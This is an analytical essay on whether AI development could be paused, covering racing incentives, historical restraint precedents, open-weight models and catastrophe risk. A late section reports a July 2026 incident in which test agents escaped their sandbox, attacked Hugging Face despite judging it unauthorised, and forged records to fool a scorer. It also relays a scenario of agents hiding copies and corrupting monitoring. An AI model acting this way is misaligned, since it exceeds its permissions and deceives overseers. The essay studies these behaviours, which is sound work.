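The claim that no single actor can prevent AI has the most support of the three. Several companies are close to the frontier, and when campaigners asked them all to pause in 2023, none of the leading ones did. Even Yudkowsky accepts a version of this claim. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. He concluded that everyone has to stop, although people who favour racing use the same claim to argue against stopping at all.

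The claim that someone else will build a technology does not by itself show that we should build it too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the argument that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The argument depends on another country racing or being likely to, and it is much weaker if the winner would not gain a decisive advantage.

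Grace adds that the situation may not be an arms race at all. In an ordinary arms race, as she models it, building costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. Building is always the better choice, whatever the other side does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units in a catastrophe. The expected results for two players, with yours given first, are these:

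| | The other builds | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You refrain | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now the best choice is to copy the other player, because you lose less by building if they build and do better by refraining if they refrain.

The result depends on the chance of catastrophe, *p*. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p* units, which is better than not building only if *p* is below 45%. If the opponent is already building, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and counting human extinction as no worse than losing an arms race is odd. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone is better than not building only when *p* is below about 8%. The 90% limit stays the same because a second builder adds no danger in this game. In reality, a second builder might add some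 by leaving both sides less time for safety work.

So fear that someone else will build can justify building, but only for a player who expects the other to go ahead. If the player expects the other to hold back, even a modest risk of extinction is enough reason to do the same.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, doubts that such a trap exists. Commenting on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), he argued that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, while the benefits of AI would spread widely. He thinks companies race because they believe the risk is small or the gains are large, not because competition forces them to. He is probably right about some companies. But the first to build a dominant system would also gain money and power that its rivals would not share, so a cautious company has reason to fear a rival getting there first.

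### When belief in inevitability makes itself true

In Grace's game, over a wide range of risks, each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If both believe that AI is inevitable, both build it, which seems to prove them right. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same loop in the history of AI forecasting. People who expect AI to transform society conclude that whoever builds it first will gain enormously, so they compete, and the competition brings the technology closer. As early as 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge cited human competitiveness as one reason to think superhuman machines were coming.

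The heads of AI companies now spread this expectation themselves. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and finds that both treat AGI as the natural next stage of human progress. Altman describes people learning, after thousands of years of discovery, to make computer chips from melted sand and thinking machines from the chips. He leaves out the investment decisions that a great many people made along the way. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences even if determinism is false.

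The American atomic bomb project continued after the original reason for it had gone. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb drove the project. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near success. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then resigned, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

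Pessimism about politics can work in the same way. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, replied to Sharpe that campaigners who call a moratorium unrealistic "make that more true". Her argument has some merit, since legislators rarely put effort into a law that even its supporters call hopeless. But a government that hopes its rival will hold back may be mistaken, and in the game above, the player who refrains while the other builds gets the worst result. A government therefore needs some evidence that its rival will hold back.

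### Five attempts at restraint

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape and infect people. No law backed the request. The field was small, its members depended on the same few funders and journals, and by Berg's account everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, and the most dangerous would have to wait.

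The US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Asilomar is a successful example of a short pause to write rules, but it gives no support to the idea that scientists would give up a valuable technology for good.

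The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, went much further on paper. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed biological ones. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people.

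In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence was suspicious but could not prove anything, and the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Most countries appear to have kept the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government now openly defends biological weapons. But the Soviet Union, one of the two states that mattered most, broke the convention for well over a decade without penalty.

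Governments tried to control nuclear weapons almost as soon as the weapons existed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked, and no country could veto punishment for violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

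*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly draw warnings from the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, such as that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is a sensible reading of 1946, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, did lock in a lead, and most of the world accepted it. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The rest promised not to build any and accepted inspections, in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

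In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan probably did as much as the treaty to keep the number down. Nobody prevented the bomb from being built or the superpowers from racing to build more, but governments greatly slowed its spread to other countries.

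Human cloning is the best example of a technology that people could probably develop but have not. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005 and the United States still has no federal statute against it. In 2018, Chinese scientists cloned monkeys, which showed that primates can be cloned. No human clone has been confirmed. But demand is tiny, because fertility clinics already help most people who want a child, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth.

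Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants may inherit, has a broader appeal, and restraint has failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Nobody has openly repeated the experiment, but the authorities did not catch it in time, and the world learned of the twins only after they were born. Commercial interest may be growing, since in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

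Supersonic airliners met opposition over their noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people beneath hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to 1,253 booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The Anglo-French Concorde flew mainly across the Atlantic, and only 14 entered airline service. It burned so much fuel that it might have failed even without the ban.

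The US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land had no planned end and lasted for more than half a century. The original complaint was the noise of sonic booms. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and set a noise limit in its place.

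### Where AI fits

| | Commercial pull at the time | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Visible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small, then large within a few years | Many biology laboratories | Poor, apart from published papers | None, only feared | Seven-month moratorium, then rules |
| Biological weapons | None | Any state with a capable drug industry | Poor | Well-known diseases, few modern attacks | Broad ban, with massive Soviet cheating |
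| Nuclear weapons | None for bombs, some for reactors | One state in 1945, dozens today | Good for tests, fair for fuel plants | Two destroyed cities | Nine nuclear states |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Small | Many laboratories and clinics | Poor before a birth | Sick and dying cloned animals | No confirmed clone, three edited children |
| Supersonic flight over land | Moderate and unproven | A few aircraft makers | Nearly perfect | Noise that anyone could hear | US ban for over 50 years |
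| Frontier AI training | Very large | A few dozen developers at most | Good for buildings, poor for what runs inside | Catastrophe feared, lesser harms visible | Undecided |

Of the five cases, recombinant DNA comes closest to AI in commercial incentive, but AI's is much stronger. Genetic engineering had hardly any products when Berg wrote his letter, while AI companies already sell each new model and use the income to build the next. None of the five cases involved stopping an industry as large as AI. Governments kept bans longest where few people stood to make money or where, as with Concorde, the business was weak from the start.

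The small number of capable actors is more encouraging for a halt. Only a few organisations can train a frontier model, just as only a few can build a nuclear bomb or an airliner. But Barnett points out that a finished model can run on only a few chips, so once the weights are public, AI becomes more like embryo editing, which many competent laboratories could attempt. Repeating the relative success of nuclear non-proliferation therefore requires restricting training.

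Biological weapons are the closest match to AI when it comes to detecting violations. Large data centres are much easier to find than secret laboratories. But chips that serve customers can also train a forbidden model, just as a vaccine plant can also grow anthrax, and an inspector outside the building cannot tell which is happening. The hardest technical issue for any AI treaty is whether monitoring inside the building could do better. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a country can secretly violate a treaty that has no monitoring.

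The worst harms of AI are predictions, as were the harms Berg feared. By contrast, people could hear sonic booms and see photographs of Hiroshima. AI already causes lesser harms such as fraud, but these mostly lead to demands for ordinary regulation. Berg's colleagues paused because of an argument alone, which is a hopeful precedent. But they were a small group of mainly academic scientists who lost a few months by waiting, and they loosened the rules when no disaster came. A government that halted AI would face pressure to loosen its rules every year that nothing went wrong, even if the halt was what had prevented the harm.

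Sharpe says that precedents like these prove that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law". They do refute the claim that people always build what they can, since one good counterexample is enough and human cloning is probably one. But they don't show how likely restraint is for AI. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, many of which still need proper study, and nobody knows how many comparable technologies went ahead despite attempts to stop them. Lists of inventions are biased the other way, because they leave out everything that people chose not to make.

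A fair test would start with technologies that people thought both feasible and valuable, find every attempt to restrain them, and follow each attempt for decades. Without such a study, people can pick cases that suit their view. The five cases here include no example of rival great powers agreeing to permanently give up a technology they both badly wanted, with reliable ways to verify compliance. Such an agreement may be impossible, or governments may just have seldom had strong enough reasons to try.

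## What cannot be reversed and what can still be halted

Even people who think governments could once have restrained AI may believe that it is now too late. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argued this in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled American models. Nobody can force safeguards onto a model that runs on a user's own hardware. Schneier put any remaining American lead at a few months. He concluded that attempts to control AI, including a pause in research, "are all futile".

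Schneier is right that nobody can take Kimi K3 back, but that doesn't mean nobody can prevent a stronger model. A released model is a fixed set of numbers, which improves only if somebody with chips and skill works on it. Schneier also argues that most controls are national while AI development is worldwide. That is a problem of cooperation between states, and it would exist even if no company had released any weights.

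### What already exists

| | Can anyone withdraw it? | Can anyone contain it? | Does it fade with age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Only what is still secret | Slowly, as better methods replace them |
| Downloaded open weights | No | Partly, through hosting companies and large buyers | They fall behind newer models but lose no ability |
| Installed chips | Yes, by seizing them or switching them off | Yes in large data centres, poorly elsewhere | Yes, within years |
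| Trained people | No | Partly, while they are few | Over decades, if they train no successors |
| Economic dependence on AI | Slowly and at great cost | Yes, if existing models stay in use | No, it grows |

Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, in 2017, and no government could now make it secret. But leading companies keep many of their newer methods secret, so a limit on publication would still keep some methods from spreading. Barnett worries especially about distributed training, in which many small groups of chips train one model together. Companies and independent groups are still publishing more efficient ways to do this, which could help developers evade a rule that covers only large data centres.

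Moonshot published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Huawei has announced support for running it on Huawei chips, so American export controls could not prevent its use. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can use them indefinitely and for any purpose. Moonshot's best chance to limit misuse came before the release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Users can often remove whatever restraint remains. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands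 of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

A release also gives other developers a starting point. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Another developer with enough chips could do the same to any published model without paying for pre-training, so halting only large pre-training runs would not prevent this.

Companies can withdraw closed models and later restore them. Anthropic withdrew two under a US Commerce Department order in June 2026. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and one of the models, Fable 5, returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. A similar order against the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro would bind only the companies that host it. It would still affect most users, because running a model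 of that size takes a server full of AI chips.

Washington has so far used milder measures against Chinese open models. It debated a ban on open weights in the summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) instead describes restrictions on government purchases and efforts by American companies to prevent distillation of their models. These measures would not stop a determined attacker, and a model's size offers only temporary protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

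Chips are easier to contain than model weights because they are physical objects and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett adds that states could, as a last resort, disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they leave no formal records, and a government that expects a halt might secretly stockpile them. But chips, unlike weights, age. Cloud companies usually write off servers over about five or six years, so a government that controlled new production would gradually gain control of most of the useful hardware.

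Expertise can die out, even though nobody can make researchers forget what they know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", because designing them takes practical judgement that people learn from one another rather than from documents. AI expertise is less likely to die out, because so much of it is already in public code. Barnett thinks a secret programme would be hard to staff because few people can advance the frontier. Those people could still move to a country outside any agreement, and restrictions on researchers would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

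Barnett also expects a halt to become more disruptive as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI. Letting existing models keep running would avoid much of that disruption. But investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would lose money even if every current product stayed on sale. As their spending grows, more people will have a reason to oppose a halt.

### How far open models trail the frontier

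The lag between open and closed models determines how quickly a new ability becomes impossible to recall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for each major open model as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first matching its score and the release of its weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The other flagship releases listed ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so these figures probably understate the lag behind the best models.

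By most other measures, the lag is four months or more. It averaged four months between January and May 2026 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Open models are further behind at hacking. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, in an analysis that appears in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

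*How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to real work. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed to an index on which that model beat every closed competitor but one. Given this evidence, four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability.

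At that rate, anyone will be able to download models as good as today's best commercial ones by about mid-2027. A halt that covered only American companies would not prevent this. Even a worldwide halt to training might not, because companies could still release models they had already trained. Governments that wanted to keep models this capable from the public would also have to restrict releases.

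We can't infer from the lag how quickly open models would improve if the leaders stopped. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed that account (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If the official is right, followers would slow down once they had no stronger American models to copy.

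### Why a fixed training limit permits stronger models

The training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the yearly fall is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, gets its headline figure from a weighted average, while the median of the same data is about 16. Companies often keep their training compute secret and tests soon become too easy, so all these estimates depend on few models.

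Suppose that in March 2023 governments had banned any training run larger than GPT-4's, as the pause letter suggested. Epoch AI's data show what developers have since achieved with less compute than that:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 100% | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 19% | 142 |
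| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 20% | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 28% | 148 |

The limit would have allowed all three later models. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points more than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek gained four points with only 5% more compute.

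These figures probably overstate what would have happened under a real limit, because the developers could learn from larger models that the limit would have prevented. Some improvements also work best in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

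If that pattern holds, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to frontier models requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a yearly gain at fixed compute in every case it estimated, though the largest gain was sixteen times the smallest.

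How long a limit would last therefore depends on how fast training methods improve, which nobody knows well. At Ho's best guess, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would achieve as much as a run of 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute. At the bottom of his range, it would match a run of only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice GPT-4's compute. A government could keep lowering the limit, restrict research on training methods, or accept that the limit only delays more capable models.

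The researcher Andy Patel claimed in *There's no such thing as pausing AI research*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, that even a worldwide halt to all AI research would only delay the day when ordinary people build human-level AI in their garages. But if research stopped, most of the savings from better methods would stop too. Cheaper chips would still help, but the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by only about a third each year. Human-level AI built in a garage might be decades away, and governments could delay it further by restricting chips.

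### Too late, or too risky to wait

Schneier argues that a halt now comes too late because powerful models are already freely available. That follows only if these models are enough to cause the harm in question, or to build something that would. They are largely enough for hacking, and a halt to training would not take that ability away. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each.

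Superintelligence is different because nobody has released one. The "too late" argument would still hold if public models could do AI research well enough to produce much stronger successors with little training. Barnett takes this possibility seriously because such a model could speed up research just by running on ordinary hardware. It is uncertain how close today's open models are to that point, but if they have reached it, a limit on large training runs has already lost most of its value.

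People who want a ban draw the opposite conclusion from irreversibility. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The reasoning is that nobody could recall a superintelligence, so development must be halted before one is built. This argument assumes that a superintelligence would be dangerous, that its makers could not reliably contain it, and that they would not get a clear warning in time to stop just short of building it. The danger is a separate question, but Barnett offers support for the other two premises.

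During training, developers spread copies of a model across many chips and regularly save more. A company that deleted a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived, which is a serious problem for a treaty. The company could still switch off a model that stayed on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. A model that could copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown would be much worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, but these might fail against shielded data centres. He also points out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, which limits advance warning.

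An irreversible change can be good. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market. Permanent access to a tool like that is a benefit. The case for halting first depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and how likely it is. It also depends on what people would lose during a halt, because lifting the halt would not restore those losses.

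Past releases are permanent, which is at least as good a reason to be cautious about the next one as to give up. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates only four as reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he works for an organisation that wants a halt. But if they are roughly right, a halt may become technically much harder while governments wait for the politics to improve.

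## The argument for stopping from the risk of catastrophe

Most people who want to halt AI development before it becomes irreversible fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to align such a system reliably.
3. If alignment failed, the damage could be worldwide and permanent.
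4. A halt would lower this risk more than any available alternative.

Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain. In their 2025 book, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so a system may behave well during training and still have goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to leave people the land and energy they need, and humanity would have no chance to correct the mistake.

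A weaker version of the argument assumes only about a 10% chance of extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI as Soares does, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They are also pessimistic, but they call even a 10% chance unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries already demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

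About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths. But the case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A halt is worthwhile if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *H*, where *p* is the risk if companies carry on, *q* is the risk if they halt first, *L* is the loss from extinction, and *H* is the harm from the halt itself. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would save 410 million lives in expectation, but cutting it only to 9.9% would save 8.2 million, which the harm from a long halt might outweigh.

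Oddly, the same formula gives people who think doom is nearly certain little reason to support a short pause. If today's methods almost guarantee extinction, pausing for six months and then resuming with the same methods would barely change the risk. On that view, a halt has to last until researchers have much better methods.

### How close companies are

Leading companies are open about this aim, so the dispute over the first premise is mostly about timing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every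 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 2,000 hours, a human working year, in the autumn of 2028.

AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. A summary by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

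Models are best at tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter because choosing what to research takes judgement.

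In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared projections from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projections overstated, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, the length of real research tasks that models could complete reliably. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

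Superintelligence may therefore be further away than METR's trend suggests. But the first premise requires only a serious chance that companies will build it before anyone solves alignment, and the evidence supports that.

### Whether anyone can align it

Scher and colleagues point out that engineers cannot read a model's goals from its weights or edit the weights to give it new ones. Engineers can reward good behaviour and hope it carries over to new situations. So far this has worked imperfectly, since users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts.

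These failures do not prove that alignment is impossible, and Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their view of how hard it is. They argue that developers have not yet solved much easier versions of the problem, in which people can still correct mistakes.

The best recent evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. It intended each agent, a single run of a model on its own exercise, to work alone and without Internet access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later investigated. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages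 and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

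Many of the exercises were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. Some reasoned that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. Others risked failing their own exercise to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents tried to fool the scorer by forging records of what they had done. A few behaved better, and at least one refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious.

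The incident strongly supports the second premise for present models. OpenAI had worked to prevent cheating, but later found that a training run for the main model had rewarded it and that cheating had increased during the run. The company was also slow to notice what its models were doing. One team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not realise what was happening. OpenAI did not link its own models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

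Sceptics say that the test invited this behaviour. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* reported that OpenAI had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that a test with the guardrails deliberately off measures the most a model can do, rather than how it normally behaves. The prompt and the missing guardrails explain why the agents were hacking, but not why they hacked a company outside the exercise. Companies will also keep testing their models' most dangerous abilities before release, so a dangerous model would probably first cause trouble in a test like this.

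There is no sign that these agents wanted to gain power or harm people, but the investigation was limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and could not question the main model. Their agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, is more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep unauthorised copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They might then corrupt its monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its research.

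Nobody can measure how close an incident came to a takeover, and Cotra accepts that these agents made little effort to hide from humans or plan for the long term. Staying hidden for months and then seizing a company would be much harder than what they did. Cotra is more convincing when she makes the more modest point that the agents' tricks for fooling the scorer also altered the records that human investigators use. Agents that wanted to deceive people could use the same tricks, so the next warning might be harder to see.

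### The "normal technology" objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such failures would lead to catastrophe. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has handled minor ones reliably. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

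A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Good cybersecurity and human approval of important decisions would limit the damage from any deception that developers missed.

The July incident partly fits this account. The models failed in a test, and OpenAI quarantined the worst one, delayed some training and tightened its controls before any catastrophe occurred. But the main model was for internal research only, so OpenAI could use it without first winning the trust of customers or regulators. Gradual adoption offers little protection against a model that does its damage inside the laboratory. The agents also reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, and a model that can do that might pass early tests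 without being trustworthy.

The essay also leaves out military AI, where rivalry could push governments to hand control to AI too soon, and it assumes that people can control AI well enough without fully aligning it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that assumption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, along with the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI would spread slowly. If AI systems soon do most AI research, society may not have the months or years it would need to adapt.

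Still, the objection is a good reason to doubt near-certain doom. People could notice and intervene at many steps between a misaligned model and human extinction. To be nearly certain of extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need to be confident that a superintelligence would get past all of those steps. The weaker version of the argument requires only a moderate chance that it would.

### What the probabilities mean

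Public estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. Scher and colleagues collect several high estimates, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower ones.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
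| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 38% of them gave at least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Their median estimate is less than one-fiftieth of Bengio's, though his covers more kinds of disaster.

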